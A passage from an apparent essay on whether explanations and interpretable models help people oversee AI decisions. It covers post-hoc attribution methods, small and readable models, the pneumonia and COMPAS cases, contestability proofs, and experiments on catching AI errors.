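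The methods are most useful to developers looking for faults. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to give up explaining black boxes to users, accept that the tools are useful for debugging. A developer needs only a lead, because it can be tested. When the newsgroup classifier's explanations pointed to the word "Posting", its makers could delete the headers, retrain the model and see what changed. A false lead would have wasted an afternoon. The loan officer can't test an explanation this way, because she can't retrain the model and has to decide on the file she has.

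Developers may still miss faults they don't already suspect. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on artificial signals planted in images, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, particularly for signals that don't stand out, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes highlighted a planted signal that the model didn't use.

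## Whether smaller, domain-specific models are easier to understand

An overseer who can't rely on explanations of a complicated model might prefer a model that needs less explaining. A popular suggestion is a small language model trained for one field. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024), a survey of such models, says that smaller, shallower models "tend to be more transparent and interpretable" than large ones. It adds that they are often preferred in healthcare, finance and law because doctors and financial analysts have to understand the decisions.

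The survey supports the claim that smaller, domain-specific models are easier to understand with citations rather than measurements. Two of the works it cites, a paper on complexity theory and a study of pneumonia patients, are not about language models. It also defines "small" very loosely. BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is small compared with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is small compared with GPT-4. The survey counts decision trees as small models too, so the claim is certainly true of some small models.

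Companies make a similar claim. TechRadar's *Small models, big wins* is an opinion piece by the chief technology officer of Hexaware Technologies, an IT services company with a commercial interest in what other businesses install. He calls the "black box" nature of large models one of the greatest concerns about them. He proposes controlling the data that the model receives, but a bank could know every document in the training data and still not know how the model reached its decision to refuse an application.

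The claim that smaller, domain-specific models are easier to understand conflates having few parameters, covering a narrow domain and having a form that a person can read. A model can easily have one of these properties without the others. The law-student network had only 941 weights and answered one narrow question, yet Wachter and colleagues thought it would be challenging to convey. COMPAS is highly specialised, but defendants can't read it. Neither a low parameter count nor a narrow domain guarantees the simple function that Günther and colleagues' theorem requires.

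### Which models make questions easy to answer

The complexity paper is about form. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its decisions. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and ask four questions. The two invented lenders can illustrate them. The first approves only applicants who have both a steady income and low debt, while the second approves anyone with at least one of these. Take the applicant who has both:

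- *What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?* A strong counterfactual answers this one: one fact at the first lender, both at the second.
- *What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are?* At the first lender it is both facts, and at the second either one will do. Such a set is called a sufficient reason.
- *Does a particular set of facts guarantee the decision?* Steady income alone does at the second lender but not at the first.
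- *If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval?* If the officer knows only about the income, the answer is one out of two at the first lender and two out of two at the second.

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work grows as the model gets bigger. In the table below, "fast" means polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

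| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Count the approvals | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that never repeats a question along a path. A decision tree is one example. A linear model adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes time that grows explosively with the size of the problem in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. The same is true of coNP-complete problems, which require proving that no counterexample exists. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete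 problems, which involve counting, are harder than those.

The smallest change that reverses a decision is easy to find in a linear model because the features don't interact. A program ranks the features by how strongly each supports the decision and flips them in that order until the decision changes. At the second lender, each fact contributes 0.3 to the score of 0.7. Removing one leaves 0.4, which is still above the threshold of 0.35, and removing both leaves 0.1. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. For a decision diagram, the program works backwards from the end points, noting at each question the fewest answers that would have to change to reach the opposite decision. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the other inputs, so in the worst case no such shortcut is available. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and 130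 have more than $10^{39}$.

The theory mostly supports the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but the ranking depends on the question. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for a decision tree. Exact counting is as hard for a linear model as for a network, although a program can approximate the count quickly for the linear model. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds much the same ordering for statements such as "even if your debt had been high, you would have been approved". A simple model can lose its advantage when a second model is added to screen out the unrealistic variants of a case that cause problems for LIME and SHAP. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that if the second model is a neural network, the questions generally become as hard to answer for the simple model as they would be for the network.

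These results give little support to the claim about small language models. Barceló and colleagues found that their hardness results hold even for networks with a few layers. A finer analysis did show a benefit from shallowness. Under a further unproved assumption, and with limits on the precision of the weights, the smallest change that would alter a decision is easier to find for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36. But a network with few layers can still be very wide. The theory also measures a computer's work, not a person's understanding. A computer could efficiently answer most of their questions about a decision tree with a million branches, but a loan officer could not read the tree. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability.

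### Choosing a readable model from the start

Rudin advises looking for a readable model before accepting an unreadable one. She argues that simple and complicated methods often do about equally well on properly prepared data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. This is her reply to the usual objection that a bank or court would lose accuracy by using a readable model.

Her argument for expecting this begins with the fact that data are limited and noisy, so they rarely single out one best model. If $L(h)$ is the error of a model $h$ from some class $\mathcal F$, and $h^*$ is the best model in that class, then the models that are nearly as good form the set

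$$R(\theta) = \{h \in \mathcal F : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \theta\}$$

where $\theta$ is a small tolerance. Rudin calls this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large, it contains functions of many different shapes, and at least one of them is probably simple. This is a reason to search, not a guarantee of success, and the search itself can take a lot of computing.

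In criminal justice, the search produced the short rule list for predicting arrest within two years. An algorithm called CORELS found it, and Rudin compares it with COMPAS:

| | Rule list | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Predict arrest if male and 18 to 20, if 21 to 23 with two or three priors, or if more than three priors | Trade secret |
| Inputs | Age, prior offences, sex | More than 130 factors, by Rudin's count |
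| Price | Free | Licence fee |
| Errors on records from Broward County, Florida | Similar to COMPAS | Similar to the rule list |

A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see from the left-hand column that the prediction would change if he had one fewer prior offence or were two years older. He can also check that the court has his age and record right. Rudin worries about typing mistakes in the data entered into COMPAS, because an error among 130 factors is easy to make and hard to notice.

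One county's records can't settle the general question, but they suggest that the courts there gained little accuracy by using a secret model. Rudin's claim about accuracy also applies mainly to tables of meaningful facts. Neural networks are clearly better for images, although she argues that developers can make parts of those networks readable too.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case for readable models. In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk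 than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

Another of the project's methods learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors knew that this was wrong as medical advice and why the data supported it. Hospitals treated pneumonia in asthmatics as an emergency, often sending them straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

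The neural network was trained on data from the same patients and had presumably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns they didn't know about. They decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that was both readable and accurate. It predicts the probability $p$ of death from a sum of separate terms:

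$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heatmap for a selected pair of features. On the records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features each, this model had an AUC of about 0.86, slightly higher than a random forest's. It too learned that asthma lowers the risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. This time the experts could see these terms and delete or redraw any of them without retraining the rest of the model.

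A model like this can contain more numbers than the law-student network, yet it is easier to understand because a doctor can look at one curve at a time, knowing that its contribution is added to the others. But she had to know about intensive care already, because she could not have learned about it from the asthma curve, and an error that matched her expectations would have been harder to spot. The experts also reviewed the whole model before anyone used it, which is easier than overseeing a decision about a single patient.

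### What small size and a narrow domain do help with

Small language models don't have this additive form. The effect of each parameter depends on the others, so reading the parameters one by one wouldn't explain the model's decisions. Reading them out at one per second would also take about 95 years for a three-billion-parameter model, and three and a half years even for BERT.

Small models are cheaper to test. *Study: specialised AI models' big advantage in precision tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) reports that a small model for classifying regulatory documents cost one-eightieth as much to run as the best of six general models. For the same money, a bank could run eighty times as many test cases, or check many more cases similar to a given one to see whether its explanation is stable. A small model can also run on the bank's own computers. The bank then has the weights,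 which gradient methods need, and can be sure that nobody changes the model between the test and the decision. A large open model offers the same access but needs more expensive hardware.

However, Chen and Varoquaux note that small models tend to be less robust when the data shift or someone perturbs the input. This matters because unusual cases are often where an overseer most needs to step in.

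A narrow domain also makes a model easier to test. If a model receives only mortgage applications, past applications are a reasonable guide to those it will receive next. Training for one field can also make a model considerably more accurate. The Cambridge Judge Business School study found that a specialised model achieved a relative gain of 38% over the best general model on anti-money-laundering documents, and 72% on documents about cryptocurrency. A relative gain of 38% could mean a rise from 60 correct answers in a hundred to 83. The study is not fully independent, because a data scientist at RegGenome, which made the specialised model, co-wrote it.

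In *Small or Large?*, Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested other people's models on pathology reports from the British Columbia Cancer Registry, so they have less of a commercial stake in the results. They further trained small models of 108 to 345 million parameters on labelled examples of each task, then compared them with a 12-billion-parameter general model that received only instructions. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, counts each category equally, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

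| Task | Labelled training reports | Small models, trained on the task | Large model, instructions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the tumour one that doctors must report? | 40,000 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Which of 19 tumour groups? | 16,000 | 0.78 to 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Which of six leukaemia types? | 1,000 | 0.60 to 0.78 | 0.65 |

Two of the small models scored lower than the large one on the leukaemia task. The best score there, 0.89, came from a small model that was first trained on a million of the registry's unlabelled reports. Without training on the task, the small models did very badly, scoring 0.01 on the tumour groups. Gondara and colleagues did not train the large model on any of the tasks, so their results are evidence for specialised training but provide little evidence about the effect of size.

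Neither study measured interpretability. Gondara and colleagues remark that small BERT-type models are better suited to explanations based on the importance of each word, but they didn't test this. Those explanations are also post-hoc attributions, so the overseer would still rely on the methods that a readable model was supposed to replace.

### Readable parts in a large language model

If a model's readability depends on its form, a large model might be readable too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to build one, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. They work at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, so they have a commercial interest.

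An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, $h$, and a final layer converts $h$ into a score for every possible next fragment of text. Steerling has an extra module between these two steps, which splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "gradient descent optimization" or "Mediterranean cuisine". $\hat u$ is a similar sum over a much larger number of concepts that nobody has named, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the final layer is linear, the score of a fragment $y$ splits in the same way:

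$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat k \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat u \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ is the final layer's list of weights for $y$. The first term divides further into one contribution per named concept. To take an invented example, a score of 2.0 for the word "approve" might consist of 0.9 from "stable employment", 0.4 from "formal tone", 0.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.2 from the remainder. These contributions are part of the model's own computation, unlike those from LIME or SHAP. If an engineer removes "stable employment" from the sum, the score drops by exactly 0.9.

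The overseer still can't see how the model decided that "stable employment" applied, because that happens outside the concept module, which holds only 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The exact sum is also less impressive than it looks, because $\varepsilon$ absorbs anything the concepts miss. They randomly drop this remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. In their example, a concept called "sports" could contain hidden information about gender.

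Nine annotators looked at lists of words associated with 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5 and those written by other annotators 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. The names usually fit, but the tests didn't measure whether anyone can use them to catch a wrong answer.

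Steerling also links its output to the parts of the prompt that influenced it and to similar passages in the training data, though Madsen and colleagues point out that similar passages are not necessarily the cause of the output. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments with smaller models, the concept module did not reduce performance more as the models grew, and their measures of interpretability improved. If this holds up, it is the opposite of what we would expect if smaller models were easier to understand. But these are the company's own measures, and Steerling, with 8 billion parameters, is still small compared with the largest models.

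### When the law limits the concepts

Some organisations need a model to use particular reasons, which can reduce its performance further. Kenny and Shah (2024) study car insurance in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*. An insurer may penalise a driver for running a red light, but not for gender or nationality. Both are easy to understand, so a model can be readable and still use reasons that the law forbids.

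They started with a BERT model that read accident statements and classified the insured driver as liable, partly liable or not liable. They then restricted it to eight concepts, such as "the insured driver took no defensive action". The restricted model compares each sentence with typical examples of each concept, keeps the best match, and adds or subtracts it according to signs an expert fixed in advance.

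With predefined concepts, the model's accuracy fell from 68.68% to 60.75% on the insurance statements and from 84.16% to 77.41% on a public set of beer reviews, an average loss of 7.34 percentage points. The structure itself did not reduce accuracy, since the model reached 69.01% on the insurance statements when it could learn its own concepts, but nobody had defined or approved those concepts.

The restricted model did not always match sentences to the right permitted concept. When people had labelled a sentence with a concept, the model's strongest match was that concept only 45.9% of the time. The task is difficult for people too, since the two companies that did the labelling agreed on only 61.2% of labels even under a lenient rule. Another version of the model processed each sentence in context and lost only 2.4 points of accuracy, but it matched the right concept just 19.8% of the time.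 An adjuster who read "no defensive action" beside a highlighted sentence would have had to check whether the sentence was about that.

Kenny and Shah also ran a pilot with eight professional claims adjusters, who each classified eight statements, half of them with the model's help. They averaged 110 seconds per statement with help and 123 without. The pilot compared the model's help only with no AI, so it can't show that the readable concepts were better than a black box's prediction alone. The adjusters made only one mistake in total, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about catching errors.

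### What people do with a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested the benefits of readability more directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and it was either clear, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box that showed only its inputs and prediction. A further group had no model.

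All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same predictions. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented rather than how good it was. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. Then they saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

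Participants with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it better. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than the others did. The researchers also included unusual apartments on which the model was badly wrong, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, where it weighted the bathrooms far too heavily. Participants who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting such mistakes than participants with a black box.

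Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered the four experiments and tested 3,800 people across them, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. They suspect that information overload caused it. People have to attend to the coefficients to predict the model's output, but they have to notice what is odd about the apartment to correct it. The participants were not estate agents, who might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule had relevant expertise, and they could question the rule without having to decide about a patient at the same time.

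## Whether knowing the model's reasons shows that a decision is right

Even if every explanation were faithful, overseers would still depend on the second premise, that a competent person who knows a model's true reasons can tell a right decision from a wrong one. Much of the field depends on this premise too. According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI aims to let people assess whether an automated decision is justified.

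The best argument for this premise is that people can check a model's reasons against what they already know, as in the flu example. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) traces part of the demand for explanations to this idea. This kind of check worked for the pneumonia model, whose asthma rule doctors recognised as wrong.

Selbst and Barocas doubt that the asthma rule is typical. If the model had instead linked the risk of death to skin cancer, a doctor would have had no good reason to dismiss the link as an accident of the data, but couldn't have explained it either. They call such a rule nonintuitive rather than inscrutable, because the doctor can follow it but can't see why it should hold. A faithful explanation makes a model less inscrutable but no more intuitive. This is a serious limit, since organisations use machine learning partly to find patterns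 that nobody would have guessed.

Their remedy is to have developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Such records can help someone judge the model, but they are the same for every applicant, so the loan officer can't use them to decide on a particular application.

### Two standards of correctness

Even when a reason is plainly absurd, the officer has to infer from it whether the decision is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) studies that inference mathematically. The paper is about people who want to contest a decision, but an overseer has to make the same inference.

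They call a decision *normatively correct* if it matches the fact that the decision maker cares about. For a bank, this means approving the people who will repay and refusing those who won't. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what the person's data warrant. Let $Y = 1$ mean that the applicant will repay, let $p(x)$ be the probability of this for people with data $x$, and suppose the bank lends above a threshold $\tau$. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, there are three decisions to compare:

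$$d^* = Y, \qquad d(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad \hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $d^*$ is normatively correct and $d(x)$ is epistemically correct. The bank's actual decision is $\hat d(\tilde x)$, which depends on the model's estimate $\hat p$ and the recorded data $\tilde x$, both of which may contain mistakes.

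If the bank lends to anyone with a better than 80% chance of repaying, it should lend to an applicant with a 90% chance. If she then loses her job and defaults, the approval was epistemically correct but normatively wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use a similar example to criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Two borrowers with identical files receive the same recommendation, and one repays while the other defaults. An overseer could get both right only by luck. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the overseer follows the AI when it is likely to do better than she would. The loan officer can therefore hope to establish only whether a decision is epistemically correct.

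### What a clash with intuition proves

People often judge decisions by rules of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues take three common rules and pair each with a type of explanation that can reveal a conflict with it:

| Rule of thumb | Explanation that conflicts with it | What the conflict proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuity: very similar people should get the same decision | A counterfactual with a tiny change | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby |
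| Monotonicity: a higher income, all else equal, should never lower the estimated chance of repayment | A LIME coefficient with the wrong sign | The model makes a wrong estimate somewhere nearby |
| Sufficient reason: certain facts are enough to settle the decision | An anchor that leads to the opposite decision | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby |

All these rules have exceptions. A lender may accept an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, and an exceptionally high income may come from volatile self-employment. But the results in the right-hand column assume that the rule is correct for the people concerned, so they are the best case for the explanation.

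In the proof for continuity, the applicant and a near neighbour ought to get the same decision, but the model gave them different ones. It was therefore wrong about one of them, and the explanation doesn't show which one.

Freiesleben and colleagues construct an example in which the mistake is about the neighbour. In a loan version of it, each applicant has a single feature $x$, between 0 and 1, which equals their real chance of repaying, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model estimates this chance as $2x$ for people below 0.5 and as $2 - 2x$ for everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

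| Real chance, $x$ | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |

The person at 0.20 learns that the model would have approved somebody just above 0.25 and complains that the two should get the same decision. They should, but the mistake is approving the person above 0.25, so if the bank corrected it, both would be refused.

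The bottom row shows the same problem with LIME. Around 0.60, the line $2 - 2x$ fits the model perfectly, but it slopes down while the real chance of repayment rises. The explanation reveals a serious fault in the model, yet the model's decision is right for this person and for everyone within 0.1 of them.

The general proof for LIME depends on how well the line fits. If the model were accurate near the applicant, its estimates would never fall as income rose. Of all such estimates, flat ones come closest to a falling line, so if the falling line fits the model's estimates better than it would fit flat ones, the model must be inaccurate somewhere nearby. The proof for anchors relies on counting cases. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the nearby cases that fall under an anchor, while a correct rule requires it to approve everyone with certain facts. If more than 5% of all nearby cases fall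 under the anchor and also have those facts, the model must have wrongly refused some of them.

The result about sufficient reasons needs a qualification. In Freiesleben and colleagues' example, the rule is to refuse people below 0.5, so it doesn't cover the applicant, who is at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover the applicant and the model had decided the other way, the decision would be wrong. But the officer could see this from the rule, the file and the recommendation, without an explanation.

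In an example from the German credit data, a decision tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the loan if the request had been 38 higher. The tree was a poor model because it was right only 68% of the time on data in which 70% of applicants were good risks. Approving everyone would have been more accurate. But a poor model can still correctly refuse an applicant, and the absurd counterfactual provides little evidence about whether this one would have repaid.

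The officer could infer more if she knew that the neighbour's approval was right, because the mistake would then have to be in the decision on her own applicant. But to know this, she would have to judge the neighbour without the model, and she could probably judge her own applicant the same way. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other types of explanation to have similar limits, but their proofs cover only these three.

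### Evidence about the case itself

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that would give the bank grounds to reverse a decision. One source is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers at the start, so the bank could have ended up with many other models from what Rudin calls the Rashomon set. Suppose it trains 100 of them, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. If she deserves approval, 60 models are wrong, and if she deserves refusal, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

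$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{approve}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

This assumes that her data are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The bound can never exceed one half, so it can't show by itself that a refusal is probably wrong. It does show that the decision was close and that the bank can't defend it just by pointing to its model. If all 100 models agreed, the bound would be zero, but they could still all be wrong.

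Wrong input data are more decisive evidence against a decision. A credit history may contain duplicate entries, or a court judgment may belong to somebody else with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have "what-if" access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If the corrected data reverse the recommendation, the bank can defend the original decision only by doubting the model it relies on. The officer who knows that her applicant's contract ends next month could change one entry and run the model again, which would answer the question that the SHAP values left open at the two invented lenders.

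Finally, someone may have relevant facts that the model didn't use. A student whose work a program flags as cheating can show her professor early drafts and the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, the philosophical rule that beliefs should depend on all the available evidence. They argue that, with ideal models, taking more facts into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. (If the decision threshold isn't a probability of one half, this holds only when mistakes are weighted by their severity.) In practice the institution has no model for drafts, letters or medical certificates, so a person has to decide how much weight to give them.

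An overseer is well placed to find errors and missing facts because she can phone the employer or ask the applicant for documents. An explanation may suggest where to look, but the evidence that justifies changing the decision comes from checks like these.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for a review

Requesting a review of a decision takes less evidence than overturning it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, adopt this lower standard and ask whether counterfactual explanations can meet it. They assume a fully automated decision, so the explanation goes to the rejected applicant rather than an overseer.

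Counterfactual explanations are most useful when the reason itself is forbidden. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to justify a review, however well the model predicts job performance. But the applicant has to receive a counterfactual that reveals the forbidden reason. Changing only the applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, even if changing both would have led to an interview. With ten forbidden features, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check. An employer can also avoid disclosing the forbidden reason by giving a different true counterfactual, such as that a doctorate would have led to an interview.

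In another of their examples, a hospital's model places Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. This is a sensible reason, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and patients with it tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that the model's pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation helped him see which fact about himself mattered, though he needed medical knowledge to make the connection. Even so, he has refuted only the model's reason. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction may still be right.

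Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded Aisha's debt-to-income ratio wrongly, she will notice only if the counterfactual includes that ratio. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote propose to fix this by letting people ask the model several counterfactual questions of their own. This would make it harder for a company to select harmless answers and would let people use what they know about themselves. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Huang and Grote would also expand *model cards*, short documents about how a model performs, to include the features that matter most on average. Case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge would help people choose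 their questions. The proposal is reasonable, but much of the improvement would come from the case workers' knowledge, and Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is tolerable.

### Mazes and risk scores

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to check. In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

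A risk score with feature weights can't be checked this way. The loan officer can confirm that 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 makes 0.70 and that the applicant has a steady income, but she still won't know whether the applicant will repay. Unlike the route through the maze, which proves the answer, the weights only describe how the model arrived at its score. Repayment also depends on events that haven't happened yet, so no explanation could make the prediction as easy to check as a maze.

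Faithfulness matters surprisingly little on this account. The AI could have guessed that there was a way through and found the route afterwards, and the route would be just as good. A checkable explanation can even make a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time alone but can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts its correct answers and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy rises to

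$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

An explanation can often confirm an answer but not refute it. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but another may work. Whether an explanation can confirm the answer also depends on the question. If the AI has to name the nearest of three exits, a route to that exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest routes to all three would help.

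Feature weights can sometimes expose a bad reason, but Fok and Weld explain why this seldom improves decisions. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. It might call a film review positive and highlight the sentences that praise the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, as the hospital's model may have been about Yaojun. A person who notices the bad reason may then reject a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

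To support their thesis, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. In 21 cases they did not. In five they clearly did, and in all five the explanation made the answer checkable. In the remaining three they also did better, but people did so without the explanations too. This pattern fits the thesis well, although Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable, and the results were already public.

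Some high-stakes decisions resemble the maze. If a lender's rules exclude anyone who is currently bankrupt and the AI cites an entry in the public register, the loan officer can look up the entry. But organisations with a clear rule and a reliable register hardly need machine learning to apply the rule.

### What a heatmap leaves open

Heatmaps fall somewhere between the maze and the risk score. A red patch over a lung shows which area influenced the network's output, but not whether the network classified it correctly. When a network reports pneumonia, the map could look the same whether it detected fluid or misclassified a blood vessel as fluid, so the radiologist has to read that part of the image herself. The map may save her some searching if the sign is small but easy to recognise once found. If the network reports that the lungs are clear, no single spot on the image can confirm this.

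This gap is one reason Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current explanations can support decisions about individual patients (*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, 2021). Similarly, *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) points out that highlighting a segment of a heart tracing doesn't prove that the algorithm's reasoning agrees with established cardiology.

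A map can also highlight something plainly irrelevant. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists examples such as surgical staples and pen marks that happened to appear with cancer in the training data. A doctor who sees such a map has good reason to ignore the network's finding. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor is in the same position as if she had no AI.

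Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing the model rigorously, on the developer's data and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. Such tests would give the doctor better grounds for relying on the model in general, but like the bank's test on old loans, they can't show whether a particular decision is right.

### Bad inputs and recurring faults

Explanations can still be useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that they are no "silver bullet" but defends them as a useful way of dealing with black boxes in medicine. For example, a faithful explanation identifies the recorded facts that mattered most, so an officer who has time to verify only two entries in a long file can check those. If one is wrong, she can correct it and run the model again.

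Explanations are more informative when collected across many cases. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (2026) describes how a map that highlights tissue folds or scanner marks may indicate that a model has learned a false pattern. A pathologist can't conclude from one such map that the diagnosis is wrong, but dozens from the same scanner give the hospital good reason to investigate the model or the scanner. Fok and Weld also think explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits than to individual decisions.

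Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs help explain the difference. Knowing that the model makes an error "somewhere nearby" is of little use to an officer with one applicant, but it helps a developer, who is responsible for the model's decisions about all similar applicants. The developer of the German credit tree could have treated the absurd counterfactual as a sign that the tree was too complicated. When Freiesleben and colleagues limited a tree to three levels, its accuracy was 73% instead of 68%.

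## Whether explanations help people catch AI errors: controlled experiments

An explanation helps an overseer only if she recognises more wrong recommendations with it than without it. Researchers can test this, the third premise of the argument, by randomly assigning people to make the same decisions unaided, with the AI's recommendations, or with both recommendations and explanations. People with explanations usually do better than people with no AI, but the recommendations alone may account for that. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers have to compare people who saw the same recommendations with and without explanations.

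### Accuracy and errors caught

Experimenters usually measure accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. But accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI recommends approval or refusal for 100 loan applications and is right about 85 of them. Without explanations, loan officers accept 85% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises from about 80% to 82.5%, while the share of the AI's errors they catch falls from 50% to 40%.

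| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted | 72.25 of 85 | 76.5 of 85 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (errors caught) | 7.5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
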